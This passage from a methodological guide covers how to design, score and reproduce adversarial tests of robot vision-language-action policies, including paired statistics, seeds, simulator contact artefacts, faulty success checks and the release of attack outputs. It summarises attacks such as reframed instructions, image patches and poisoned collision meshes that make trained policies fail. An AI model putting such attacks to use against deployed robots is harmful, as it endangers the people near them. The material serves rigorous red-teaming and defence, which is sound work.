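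Six episodes stayed on task under attack. If each came from a different task, that would suggest that the attack works on nearly every task and sometimes fails by chance. If they were all five episodes of one task and one of another, that would suggest that some tasks are immune. The attack succeeded in 44 episodes either way, but the second pattern leaves much more doubt about whether it would work on an eleventh task.

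Statisticians describe this clustering with a correlation $\rho$ between two episodes of the same task. With $n$ episodes in all and $m$ per task, the sample contains about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent episodes. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 50 episodes are worth about 17, and the interval for 88% widens from 76–94% to 65–97%. More seeds hardly help. With 50 seeds per task instead of five, the tester would run 500 episodes and have the equivalent of 20 independent ones. New tasks help much more.

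A simple way to allow for clustering is to treat each task as one observation. The tester records whether the attack or the control disrupted more episodes on each task, then applies the coin-toss calculation to the tasks. The SmolVLA counts are enough to do this without the results for each task. Eight tasks contain only 40 episodes, so 44 disrupted episodes must involve at least nine tasks. The attack therefore did more damage than the rewording on nine or ten tasks, and less on none, which gives a $p$ of 0.004 or 0.002. The attack still clearly beats the rewording, but the evidence is far weaker than it would be with a $p$ of $2.3 \times 10^{-13}$.

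With few tasks, a difference that is significant when counted by round may not be significant when counted by task. The PyPI page for *paired eval*, a software package that compares two systems on the same tasks, gives an example with four tasks and four rounds of each. Both systems always solve two of the tasks, and one system wins all eight rounds on the other two. The package labels the difference significant when counted by round, with $p$ = 0.008, but counting by task gives $p$ = 0.506, because $p$ can't fall below 0.5 when the systems differ on only two tasks.

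By the same reasoning, a comparison by task needs at least six tasks to reach the 5% threshold. RoboSpoof has five, so it can't reach the threshold even with 12 repeats and five models. This limits what can be concluded from the study about harmful tasks in general, but it doesn't cast doubt on the very large effect of blur on those five tasks.

The right sample size depends on the claim. For a factory whose robot does only these ten tasks, it can be the number of episodes. The claim that "SmolVLA is vulnerable to reframed instructions" also covers tasks that nobody tested, so the sample size should be the number of tasks.

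### Searching and scoring on the same episodes

Part of the winning candidate's score in an attack search is due to luck, and that part can be large when each candidate is tested on only a few episodes.

Suppose a policy fails 10% of episodes with no attack, and a tester tries 20 edits that are all harmless, with ten episodes each. For any one edit, the chance of three or more failures is 7.0%. The chance that at least one of the 20 edits shows three or more is

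$$1 - (1 - 0.0702)^{20} = 0.77$$

If a tester tries 20 edits that have no effect, each on ten episodes, and the policy fails about 10% of the time anyway, the edit with the most failures will fail in three episodes on average. The tester would then report a 30% failure rate for an edit that does nothing. Testing a control on the same ten episodes doesn't fix this, because the control is a single harmless change that fails about 10% of the time, while the "attack" was chosen from 20 edits for having the most failures.

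The tester should freeze the chosen attack, then run it and its controls on episodes that were not used in the search. For a universal attack, new seeds are enough to support a claim about the same tasks, but a claim about other tasks also needs held-out tasks, as in the SABER tests. A per-episode attack has no fixed change to reuse, so the tester should run the whole search on new starting states, then rerun each attack it selects with new random seeds for the policy.

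The held-out episodes provide an independent test only once. If the tester adjusts the attack after a disappointing final score and reruns the same episodes, those episodes become part of the search.

### How many episodes to run

The number of pairs a test needs depends on the smallest difference the tester wants to detect and on how often pairs disagree by chance. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the two failure rates and $\psi$ the share of discordant pairs. For an 80% chance of reaching the 5% threshold, the usual approximation is

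$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

The exact McNemar test needs about $1/\delta$ more. The table includes that addition:

| Fails only under attack | Fails only in the control | Difference | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 2% | 50 points | 17 |
| 22% | 2% | 20 points | 50 |
| 15% | 5% | 10 points | 165 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | 490 |

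In simulation, the 490 pairs in the last row are affordable. With SmolVLA, they would take 38 GPU-hours and cost about $30 at the price Provael's developer paid. Most groups can't run that many on hardware. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) say that hardware tests usually have 10 to 60 trials per setting, because someone has to reset the scene each time and large policies run slowly. With 50 or 60 pairs, a hardware test can reliably detect a difference of about 20 points but will usually miss one of 10.

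The table assumes independent pairs, so a tester who wants to generalise to new tasks needs more pairs, preferably spread over more tasks. Controls also raise the cost. With $500, Provael's developer could run about 40 ten-task screens without controls or 27 with them, and would choose the 27. That seems right, because a high success rate is hard to interpret without a control, whatever the sample size.

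### Stopping early

Checking results as they come in, and stopping once they are significant, raises the chance of a false alarm in an ordinary test. This is tempting on a physical robot because a large effect often becomes obvious long before the planned number of trials. If the attack has no effect and the tester checks five times at evenly spaced points, stopping as soon as $p$ falls below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% instead of 5%. Adding trials because the first result was "almost significant" raises it in the same way, and Snyder and colleagues call this practice p-hacking.

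The STEP method allows a check after every pair of trials. The tester first fixes the acceptable false-alarm rate and the maximum number of trials. After each pair, the software uses the number of successes in each condition and the number of trials so far to decide whether one condition is better or another pair is needed. The developers set the boundaries between these outcomes so that the total risk of a false alarm across all checks stays below the fixed rate, whatever the true success rates are, since nobody knows them in advance. If the tester reaches the maximum without a verdict, the comparison is inconclusive.

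STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests, and it saved the most in close comparisons, which need the most trials. In one comparison over several tasks, it saved more than 160 simulated rollouts. Snyder and colleagues designed it to compare two policies, but they point out that it can also compare one policy in two environments, so it can be used to compare a policy with and without an attack.

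STEP is an imperfect fit for attack tests. It assumes that starting states are independent random draws, so ten tasks with five seeds each would violate that assumption unless the tester picks a task at random for each trial. It also uses only the total number of successes in each condition, so it loses the extra information from matched seeds.

A tester who wants to keep the matched pairs can use the cruder method of planning a few checks and dividing the 5% significance level between them. With five checks, one after every ten pairs, each uses a threshold of 0.01. Eight discordant pairs, all in the same direction, meet that threshold with a p-value of 0.0078. In the SmolVLA test, about 86% of pairs were discordant, so the test would probably have stopped after the first or second check, with 10 or 20 pairs instead of 50. The developer would have known sooner that the attack worked, but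 the interval for how often it worked would have been much wider. Early stopping also tends to exaggerate the effect, because the test stops when the results happen to look strong.

Scores with more detail than success or failure can shorten a test further, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to them. A reasonable score for attacks would be how much of the task the robot completed, not how much its actions changed, since larger changes don't always cause more failures.

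### Several attacks at once

A full Provael screen runs eight attacks. If none of them has any effect and the tester applies the 5% threshold to each, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With eight attacks, each needs $p$ below 0.00625, which takes at least nine discordant pairs, all in the same direction, instead of six. Holm's method is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by eight, the next smallest with 5% divided by seven, and so on, stopping at the first comparison that fails.

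The effect of the reframed instruction on SmolVLA remains statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight attacks. The corrected $p$ is very small when episodes are the unit of analysis. It is between 0.016 and 0.031 when tasks are the unit, which is much closer to the significance threshold than one would expect from the published figure.

Ranking attacks against each other takes more episodes than comparing each with a control, because 17 attacks give 17 comparisons with a control but 136 between pairs of attacks. *AnyRank* (2026), which ranks robot policies, notes that Bonferroni corrections lose much of their power with so many comparisons. It uses graphical testing instead. Each comparison starts with a share of the permitted false-alarm risk, and when one is significant, its share passes to the remaining comparisons. *AnyRank* combines this with sequential sampling,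 so the tester can also stop early. Most attack tests don't need a full ranking, and a tester who only wants to know which attacks work can save many episodes by comparing each attack only with the control.

### What a null result permits one to say

Two of the eight attacks in Provael's published run each disrupted 0 of 50 episodes. The Wilson upper limit for that result is 7%, so each attack probably disrupts fewer than 7% of SmolVLA's episodes on these ten tasks. The limit is much higher for other tasks because the run included only ten. The upper limit for 0 of 10 tasks is 28%, so either attack might still work on a quarter of similar tasks.

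To bring the upper limit on an attack's success rate down to 1%, a tester needs 381 independent episodes without a single success. For a limit of 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,840. A policy that occasionally fails with no attack is unlikely to produce such a run, so the tester should instead put limits on the difference in failure rate between the attack and the control.

A large p-value doesn't establish that two conditions are equal. Comparing nonsense text with no attack gave p = 0.25, but if we treat the two sets of episodes as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 16 percentage points fewer disruptions with nonsense text to 2 points more. The developer can reasonably say that nonsense text does little harm, because the interval includes an increase of at most 2 points. With ten episodes per condition and no failures in either, the interval would run from 28 points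 fewer to 28 points more, and finding no difference would mean very little.

These limits apply only to the attack that the tester ran, at the budget it had. If a search with 500 queries finds no successful attack on 50 starting states, the tester can say that this search probably succeeds on fewer than 7% of such states, but running more episodes of it can't limit how often a stronger search would succeed.

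## Making a run repeatable

A test on a robot policy can be repeatable in three senses. Someone can replay a stored run exactly, rerun the same code and get the same success rates, or reach the same finding with independently written code.

| Aim | What it requires | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The recorded actions and starting states, the same simulator version and often the same hardware | Those actions really do produce the recorded outcome |
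| Rerun | The code, the checkpoint (the file of trained weights), the episode list and all settings | The rates don't depend on one lucky execution |
| Independent reproduction | A description complete enough for someone else to write the software | The finding doesn't depend on a bug in one codebase |

To replay a run, the software sends the stored actions to the simulator instead of calling the policy. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts a replay as a full match only if it has the same order of actions, number of physics steps and final outcome as the original, and its recorded positions are within 5 mm of the original positions.

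Replaying a fixed list of actions can't show that the policy would choose them again. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) notes that closed-loop rollouts don't repeat bit for bit. A tiny difference in one image can change the policy's next action.

Before a rerun, the tester should decide how close the two success rates have to be to count as a match. RoboScope Kit treats two evaluations as equivalent if the 95% interval for the difference between their success rates lies between −2 and +2 percentage points. A match doesn't rule out a bug in the code, because the rerun would repeat it.

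Independent reproduction is harder, though it often works for clean success rates. *vla-eval* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six published policies on LIBERO with its own evaluation software, and all six came within 2.1 points of the published or reference rates. On the SimplerEnv benchmark, two of three policies fell 6 and 8 points short.

Anyone reproducing an attack should first match the policy's published clean rate. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) describes such a check on seven policies, six of which came within 1.9 points. The exception was SmolVLA, which scored 76.4% instead of the published 87.3% because its public checkpoint was trained with only an eighth of the published budget. A tester who attacked that checkpoint and compared the result with the published clean rate would wrongly attribute 11 points of the drop to the attack.

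### How often repeated evaluations agree

In a report published in November 2026, Wu and colleagues compared their own evaluator, RoboScope Kit, with three others to see how much results vary between evaluators and between repeat runs of the same evaluator. They ran one checkpoint on the same 500 episodes of LIBERO's Long suite three times with each evaluator. The official evaluator, from the StarVLA codebase, runs one simulator and one copy of the model, while the other three run many simulators at once.

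| System | Success rate | Same outcome in repeated runs | Difference from official rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official StarVLA | 90.2% | 100% | – |
| RoboScope Kit | 89.9% | 97.8–99.0% | −0.3 points (−0.8 to 0.0) |
| vla-eval | 89.8% | 93.6–95.0% | −0.4 points (−1.6 to +0.7) |
| RLinf | 90.3% | 86.2–88.4% | +0.1 points (−2.6 to +3.3) |

RLinf's average is the closest to the official one, but RLinf is the only system that doesn't meet the 2-point standard, because so many individual episodes change. The likely cause is a bug. RLinf doesn't set this policy to evaluation mode, so the policy adds random noise to its actions at any temperature setting.

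Variation between runs would distort an attack test. About 13% of RLinf's episodes change outcome between runs, and roughly half of those change from success to failure. With a clean success rate of 90%, an attack with no effect would therefore appear to break about 7% of the episodes that normally succeed.

Running simulators in parallel can also change the results. With 2 to 20 simulators, RoboScope Kit's outcomes differed from its single-simulator outcomes in 1 to 28 of the 500 episodes, though the total number of successes never changed by more than ten. With one simulator and one copy of the model, RoboScope Kit matched the official evaluator on all 500. A tester can therefore search with many simulators, then run the final paired comparison with one.

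### Seeds and starting states

The policy, the simulator and the attacker may all use random numbers, and each needs its own seed and generator. If they share a generator, one extra query by the attacker changes which random numbers the others get afterwards, and the policy may then act differently even if the attack has no effect.

Two runs with the same seeds and episode numbers can start from different states. Islam (2026), in *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran four LIBERO simulators together in LeRobot, a widely used robot-learning library. Two simulators ended their episodes after 8 steps and two after 40. The next four episodes should have used starting states 4, 5, 6 and 7, but they used 20, 5, 22 and 7, because each simulator advances its own counter whenever it resets.

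An attack could trigger this fault by itself, because clean episodes end when the robot succeeds, while attacked ones tend to run to the step limit. The two runs can then reset in a different order and diverge. In another mode, all ten episodes of a run started from the same state. Islam used scripted controllers instead of real VLAs and didn't estimate how many published results have the problem.

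To pair runs correctly, testers can log the starting state that the simulator actually loaded, preferably with a fingerprint of the scene, and check that it matches within each pair before applying a McNemar test. Islam gives an invented example in which wrong pairing changes the p-value from 0.109 to 0.00003.

### Arithmetic and physics

Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. A GPU splits long sums between parallel processors, and the order of addition can vary from run to run. *PhysLDM* (2026) explains that some physical systems amplify these errors, which would otherwise be harmless. For example, a gripper that barely catches the rim of a cup in one run may slip off in the next.

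*GPUSimBench* (2026) found that GPU physics simulators, such as Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, gave different results across runs even with fixed seeds and no task randomisation. Tiny differences changed the order in which the software resolved contacts between objects, and these effects accumulated.

Results can also differ between types of ordinary processor. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of simulated agents that learn in a shared space, ran 832 configurations twice with identical code and seeds on a cluster with mixed processor types. Only 389 gave identical results. One configuration always averaged 1.60 collisions on one type of processor and 2.00 on another.

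If the clean runs use one machine and the attacked runs another, a difference between the machines can look like an effect of the attack. The tester should use the same hardware for both or assign runs to machines at random. *RoboDojo* (2026) reports stable scores across three GPUs, but all three were the same model, so the result is weak evidence that scores would be stable on mixed hardware.

Processing several inputs together in a batch can also change the policy's actions slightly. Wu and colleagues ran vla-eval on RoboTwin without batching because batching changed the outcomes. An attacker who searches in batches should therefore confirm the chosen attack at the batch size used for the final test.

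RoboTwin can load different objects for the same seed on different computers, because it picks some object models from an unsorted folder listing whose order depends on the file system. On one machine, 18 of 500 seeds produced a different object from the one on record, and the written instruction could then describe an object that wasn't there. Sorting the listing, or logging which model was loaded, prevents this.

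### Timing and action chunks

Most simulators wait for the policy, so a slow network only makes the test longer. But a physical robot can keep executing an outdated action chunk while the policy computes the next one, as *FluxVLA Engine* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) points out. The same policy may then do worse on a slower GPU.

An attack that makes extra policy calls during an episode, as BadWAM does, could seem more effective than it is, because the delay alone might make the robot fail. A suitable control makes the same number of calls but passes on the clean image. The tester should also log when the camera took each image, when the policy's answer arrived and which actions the robot had already committed to.

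The length of the action chunk affects both the policy's behaviour and the number of queries an attack needs, so the record should give how many steps are predicted and how many are executed. It should give the final values rather than those stored in the checkpoint, since one RoboTwin checkpoint stores 15 for a chunk of 16 steps.

### Image preprocessing and action scaling

Small differences in the code around the policy can matter more than the seed. Choi and colleagues found several while reproducing published scores:

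- Reading the arm's state from the wrong source reduced the success rate of X-VLA on LIBERO from 97.8% to 42%.
- A different convention for converting rotations reduced OpenVLA-OFT's rate on the Long suite from 95% to 56%.
- Leaving out an undocumented crop of the camera image cost OpenVLA about 3 points.
- Confusing relative movements with absolute positions gave a success rate of zero.

Large errors like these are easy to spot in clean runs, but smaller ones can pass for normal variation. The same StarVLA checkpoint succeeded in 439 of 500 episodes with one version of the surrounding code and 451 with another. The versions differed in how they resized images, scaled actions and determined when to close the gripper.

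For image attacks, the tester also needs to say whether the attacker changes the image before or after cropping and resizing. Cropping can remove part of a patch near the edge, and resizing can blur it, so the same patch file may work in one codebase and fail in another. Saving a few of the exact images that reach the network, along with the resulting actions, lets others find such differences quickly.

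### Hosted models

If the company that hosts a model updates or withdraws it, nobody outside the company can rerun the test. CodeActionBench shows how much results vary even while the model remains available and unchanged. It tests nine configurations, each consisting of a general-purpose model and the software that manages it. Each configuration controls a simulated two-armed robot by calling tools and writing programs. Lyu and colleagues gave every configuration three attempts at each of 25 tasks, always in the same scene but without fixed sampling seeds.

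Claude Opus 5, using the benchmark's own management software, succeeded in 37 of 75 attempts. It solved seven tasks every time, failed six every time, and had mixed results on the other 12. If a tester labelled one attempt at each task "clean" and another "attacked", without attacking anything, on average about a third of the tasks that succeeded in the "clean" attempt would fail in the "attacked" one. For GPT-6 Astra, the most successful model, the figure would be about 13%.

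The management software also affects the results. With Claude Code instead, the number of tasks Opus 5 solved at least once fell from 19 to 14, although its overall success rate fell by only 4 points.

A tester can limit some of this by making several attempts per scene and condition, alternating clean and attacked runs over the same days, and repeating some clean runs at the end to see if the model has changed. A file hash, which is a short code computed from a file's contents, changes if the file changes, but a model's name can stay the same when its weights change. *ETA* (2026) gives hashes for its prompt, tools and task list but identifies its hosted planner only as gpt-5.6-luna, so every published hash would still match if the provider altered that model. Even then, complete logs would let later readers check the scoring and replay the robot's actions.

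### What to release

For every run, RoboScope Kit saves the episode list, hashes of that list and of the checkpoint, the software versions, the number of simulators and model copies, and each episode's outcome and length. Wu and colleagues also record the hardware. An attack test needs all of this and more:

- The episode list, with the task, instruction, seeds and loaded starting state of every episode, in order.
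- The checkpoint's hash and where to get the file.
- Exact versions of the policy code, simulator, harness and attack, with the settings for images, actions and chunks. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) admits that it has no record of which version of the policy code it used, a gap that is hard to fill afterwards.
- The CPU and GPU models, the number of parallel simulators and the batch size.
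- The query log, with every candidate, the policy's response and the unit of counting.
- The attack outputs, meaning the final images, instructions or scene changes, and the matching controls.
- The result of every episode in every condition, including its length and why it stopped.
- Failed and abandoned runs, with the reason for each.

Averages are a poor substitute for the results of each episode. Jiang and colleagues examined claims of record scores on LIBERO and, from the published averages, could confirm statistical significance for only 19.8% of the improvements. Many of the other improvements may be real, but the averages don't show which episodes changed.

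If abandoned runs go unreported, a tester can drop the inconvenient ones. CodeActionBench excludes superseded runs and documented infrastructure failures, which is reasonable if readers can see what was excluded. *ETA* keeps all 400 of its episodes and marks three as affected by infrastructure faults, which is better. When a simulator crashes, RoboScope Kit discards the unfinished batch and restarts it. That is right for scoring, but an attack harness still has to count the queries made in the discarded batch.

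### Releasing the attack itself

Other researchers need the attack outputs to replay the attacked runs and to check whether a patch simply covered the cup or an altered instruction asked for a different task. But the outputs are the most useful item on this list to someone who wants to do harm, because they give a finished attack to a person who couldn't have run the search.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* tests what happens when someone corrupts a policy's written reasoning, and its release plan includes the corruption code and the record of every episode. Releasing both seems right for a public model in a simulator. The case for withholding a short instruction that redirects a commercial robot is much stronger, since anyone who can type to the robot could use it. But withholding the instruction achieves little if the search code and the policy are public and a new search costs a few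 dollars.

There are several options between full release and secrecy:

- Delayed release. The tester sends the attack to the policy's developer and publishes it after a fix or on an agreed date. Publishing its hash at once lets readers confirm later that the file is the original. A short instruction needs a long random string added before hashing, because otherwise someone could hash likely edits until one matched.
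- Controlled access. Researchers who identify themselves and accept conditions receive the files, so some outsiders can replay the runs.
- Testing on a server. Others submit a policy and get back its results, but never receive the attack. The server has to stop submitted policies from sending the attack's images or text back out.
- Partial release. The tester publishes attacks on an old public checkpoint and withholds those that work on robots in use.

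The controls, query counts and episode outcomes reveal little about how to build the attack, so a tester can usually publish them in full.

### What a repeat costs

In simulation, cost is rarely a good reason not to repeat a run. Provael's 400-episode screen of SmolVLA took 15.4 GPU-hours and cost $12.29, 21% more than its developer had estimated. The 200 control episodes cost about another $6.15. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports three complete runs for each policy, with different fixed seeds. Three runs of Provael's screen and controls would cost about $55, though larger policies and attacks that search for each change would cost more.

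Provael can't resume an interrupted attack, so its developer runs each task in a separate container. A crash then loses one task instead of up to a day's work, and each task produces its own report, which the developer can sign.

Hosted models are far more expensive to test. At list prices, the 675 attempts in CodeActionBench cost about $1,900. Each attempt cost $2.79, roughly 90 times as much as a SmolVLA episode. Even three attempts per scene are therefore expensive, and a paired attack test would often need more because results vary between attempts.

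## What a simulator result shows and how a simulator can mislead

Making a run repeatable does not remove the simulator's errors. If a policy fails 60% of attacked episodes, the result directly shows only that this checkpoint, with this code around it, fails that often on these tasks, given this physics engine, these rendered images and this test for success. A wider claim can be wrong because the simulated physics is inaccurate, the images differ from those of a real camera, or the policy has partly memorised the benchmark.

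### Objects that fly out of baskets

In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to put a can in a basket. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode in which the policy did this correctly and let go. Within one 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot wasn't touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

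They call this a contact artefact. Their software, SimuGuard, records every physics step and looks for artefacts in three stages:

1. It finds objects that suddenly speed up just after touching something. The object must be moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, must have changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one step, and must then travel at least 4 cm.
2. It discards cases that gravity explains, by comparing the object's speed with the speed it would have gained by falling.
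3. It discards cases in which the robot pushed the object indirectly, for example by shoving the basket that held it.

Across all 50 RoboTwin tasks, an artefact appeared in 80 of 2,060 episodes (4%) of a policy called LingBot-VA, but in 52 of its 190 failures (27%). Forty of those 52 failures came from five tasks that involve baskets or stacked bowls, where LingBot-VA failed 44 times in total. RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way.

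The cause is a fixed threshold in PhysX, the physics engine that SAPIEN uses. The engine treats very small triangles as having no area, and parts of a thin basket wall fall below the threshold. PhysX then calculates that the can and the wall overlap by about 2 cm when they aren't touching, and removes the false overlap in a single step, which throws the can.

To measure the effect on scores, Zhou, Wu and colleagues replayed the affected episodes with the same actions, but made the engine separate the objects slowly for 0.3 seconds around the artefact. Of the 40 failures, 21 became successes, while 10 of 19 successes that contained an artefact became failures. The success rate on the five tasks rose from 83.1% to 87.3%. The same change altered none of 133 episodes without an artefact. When they corrected the threshold and ran the policy again, it succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, compared with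 89 in the original engine.

LIBERO, which uses a different physics engine, had artefacts in only 2 of 400 episodes. However, 650 of its 2,000 stored starting states place objects partly inside the table or floor. These objects settle before the policy acts, and the success rate hardly changes.

RoboTwin results are more vulnerable to simulator artefacts. Subtracting the clean failure rate doesn't necessarily correct for them, because an attack that changes where the robot releases objects may also change how often artefacts occur. BadWAM reports a drop of only 7.7 points on RoboTwin, so extra artefacts could account for part of it.

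The detector can't settle such questions alone. When people checked 200 of its flags on two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, they judged fewer than a third to be real artefacts.

### Success checks that disagree with the instruction

Even when the physics is correct, the code that decides whether an episode succeeded can be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for such errors in 142 tasks from three benchmarks. A language model compared each task's instruction with its checking code and suggested situations in which the two would disagree. The software recreated these situations in the simulator, and a second model examined the images.

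The search found 61 defects in 49 tasks. In 40 of the defects, the code accepted incomplete work. For example, one check accepted a computer mouse as placed on a stand while the gripper still held it 21 cm above, because the code read the command to open the gripper and not the position of the fingers. In the other 21 defects, the code rejected work that satisfied the instruction. For example, when a robot was told to pick up two bottles, the code marked the attempt as a failure unless the robot also brought them to the centre of the table.

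When Song and colleagues repaired the checks and rescored the same episodes, up to 9.1% of a policy's results changed. An attack test can be wrong because a check is too strict or too lenient. If an altered image makes the robot pick up the bottles correctly but hold them slightly to the left, a strict check will fail the episode and the harness will record a successful attack. If the attack makes the robot stop halfway, a lenient check may still pass the episode.

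### Why an attack search finds the simulator's faults

An ordinary evaluation runs into simulator faults only by chance, but an attack search can select for them, because it tries hundreds of changes and keeps any that make the task fail, whatever the reason. If it's easier to trigger a false contact than to confuse the policy, the search will tend to find false contacts. Reinforcement-learning agents have exploited simulator bugs in the same way during training.

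Searches that move or rotate objects are the most exposed to simulator contact errors, because they can directly create a contact that the simulator handles badly. Image and instruction attacks can do so only by changing the robot's movements.

A tester should therefore watch the failures a search finds and repeat them with different physics settings. If a failure disappears when the engine separates objects more slowly, the attack probably depended on the simulator. The new setting should take effect just before the suspicious contact, because when Zhou, Wu and colleagues changed settings from the start of an episode, some failures without any artefact also became successes.

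Some simulator settings affect clean scores just as strongly. The can in one RoboTwin task weighs 10 grams, and increasing its weight to 100 grams raised LingBot-VA's success rate on that task from 74.4% to 95.6%.

### Same appearance, different shape

A simulated object has two shapes. The visual mesh determines what it looks like, and the collision mesh determines what the gripper touches. Developers simplify the collision mesh to save computing time, so a mug that looks smoothly curved may be a set of blocks in the physics engine.

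*Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) showed how much can depend on this difference. In its scenario, an attacker alters a 3D object's collision mesh but not its appearance, then publishes the object for free. A developer downloads it, trains a policy with it in simulation, and tests the policy in the same simulation. The attacker never has access to the policy.

The trained policies looked normal in the altered simulation, where they picked up objects in about 89% of attempts. When the researchers restored the correct collision meshes and changed nothing else, the success rate fell by 56 percentage points on average. On a drawer-opening task, it fell from 100% to zero. With a physical arm and three objects, the average drop was about 62 points.

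The problem isn't visible in the camera images, and a test in the same simulator can't detect it. It is also hard to find by measuring how much the two meshes differ, because that difference varies widely among legitimate objects too.

The study shows that a grasp can be reliable with one collision mesh and fail with another that looks identical. An attack that moves a robot's grip by a centimetre could therefore succeed or fail depending on a shape the tester doesn't see. The study altered the meshes deliberately and trained policies on them, so it doesn't show that ordinary simplification causes errors this large. Testers can display the collision meshes of the objects that matter most and repeat some episodes with more detailed meshes.

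### Images that are too clean

Rendered images usually lack the noise and blur of real cameras, and some policies are much more sensitive to these than others. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) added motion blur to the camera images of seven policies. UniVLA kept only 2% of its clean success rate, while TBD-VLA kept about 68%. Tests in a simulator that renders only sharp images would miss this weakness in UniVLA, even though a real camera might trigger it without any attacker.

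An attack on the fixed camera may look weak only because the robot has a second camera on its wrist. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed camera's image with a black frame but left the wrist camera working, and three policies still completed between 43% and 67% of tasks. With both images black, they completed almost none. The tester should therefore say which images the attacker controls.

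### How much of LIBERO do policies memorise?

LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from small differences in where the objects start. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIBERO-PRO* that policies can therefore score well by repeating learned movements. In their examples, a policy told to pick up the salad dressing picked up a can of soup that had taken its place. When no object was there, it closed its gripper on empty air. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters.

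Three policies scored above 90% on the original benchmark but failed almost every task when the researchers moved the objects or changed the tasks. The main exception was π0.5, which still completed 38% of tasks in the Goal suite after the objects moved.

Fei and colleagues tested ten policies with less drastic changes. The table shows success rates for three of them:

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
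|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera moved | 1.1% | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot starts in a different pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Instruction reworded | 26.8% | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Lighting changed | 4.4% | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Objects added or moved | 31.6% | 77.1% | 70.4% |

Jiang and colleagues object that many of these changes fall outside the training data, so the drops might reflect weak generalisation rather than memorisation. They drew new starting states for LIBERO from the same program that produced the originals. The success rates of three policies changed by less than one point, so the policies had not memorised the exact test states.

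But Jiang and colleagues also found that a policy needs very little understanding to score well on LIBERO. They built a small model that couldn't read and gave it each task's number instead of the instruction. It completed between 92.4% and 100% of tasks on the four suites. On another benchmark, CALVIN, three policies did worse when the researchers moved the blocks to other positions within the range that the training data covered. So policies can fit a benchmark's narrow range of conditions without memorising each test state.

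Newer policies perform better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its own policy scores 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 98.2% on the original LIBERO. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.6% for π0.5 and 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT on the same benchmark, LIBERO-Plus. The near-zero scores of 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how the best policies of late 2026 perform.

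Harsher conditions still cause large drops in success rates. Chen and colleagues tested the seven policies under 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths, in 93,800 episodes including clean runs. Success rates fell from 79% to 97% in clean runs to averages of 40% to 63% under disturbance. The limit of 220 steps may account for some of these failures.

### What this does to an attack's drop

A drop from 95% to 60% sounds serious, but ordinary disturbances can cause drops that large, so it means little without a control condition.

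SABER's edited instructions reduced π0's success rate by 26.7 points. The reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus, which nobody had optimised to cause failures, reduced it by 33.2 points. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different tasks and the LIBERO-Plus instructions differ more from the originals. Still, it gives little reason to think that SABER's edits are more harmful than unfamiliar wording.

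The measured effect of an attack also depends on the baseline. If an attack leaves π0.5 with a success rate of 50%, the drop is 47 points from its clean rate of 97%, but about 13 points from its average of 62.7% under the LIBERO-MOR disturbances. The second figure is closer to the extra harm an attacker could do where such disturbances are common.

Memorisation can also make a policy look robust. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as usual on LIBERO's Object suite when given a blank instruction, presumably because the scene was enough to identify the task. An instruction attack that fails on such a policy may show only that the policy hardly uses the instruction.

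In the LIBERO-MOR tests, OpenVLA-OFT almost never succeeded when the instruction contained distracting content, even at the mildest level, so the blank-instruction result doesn't show that the policy ignores text. A tester should try both blank and distracting instructions before interpreting an instruction attack.

### Do simulated success rates predict real ones?

SIMPLER (2024), the work behind the SimplerEnv benchmark, provides the best-known early evidence that a simulator can rank policies in a similar order to tests on real robots. It matched the simulator's images and movements to those of real robots.

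That agreement depends on how the policies are trained. Jiang and colleagues trained small models on simulated demonstrations recorded in conditions very close to those of the SimplerEnv test. The models scored 94.8%, almost the same as the 95.8% scored by X-VLA, a much larger policy trained on broad real and simulated data. No one would expect the small models to match X-VLA on a real robot.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) used the same objects and starting positions in simulation and on a physical arm. Another approach uses a learned video simulator, a network that predicts the next camera images from the robot's actions, and the policy responds to those images. *BWM* (2026) describes such a simulator and compares its predictions with results on a real robot.

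| Comparison with a real robot | Sample | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Badithela and colleagues, diffusion policy | 60 objects | 0.72 |
| The same study, π0 from four starting positions | 60 pairs | 0.59 |
| The same study, π0 without the hardest position | 60 pairs | −0.05 |
| Zhou, Wu and colleagues, original RoboTwin | 5 models | 0.40 (ranks) |
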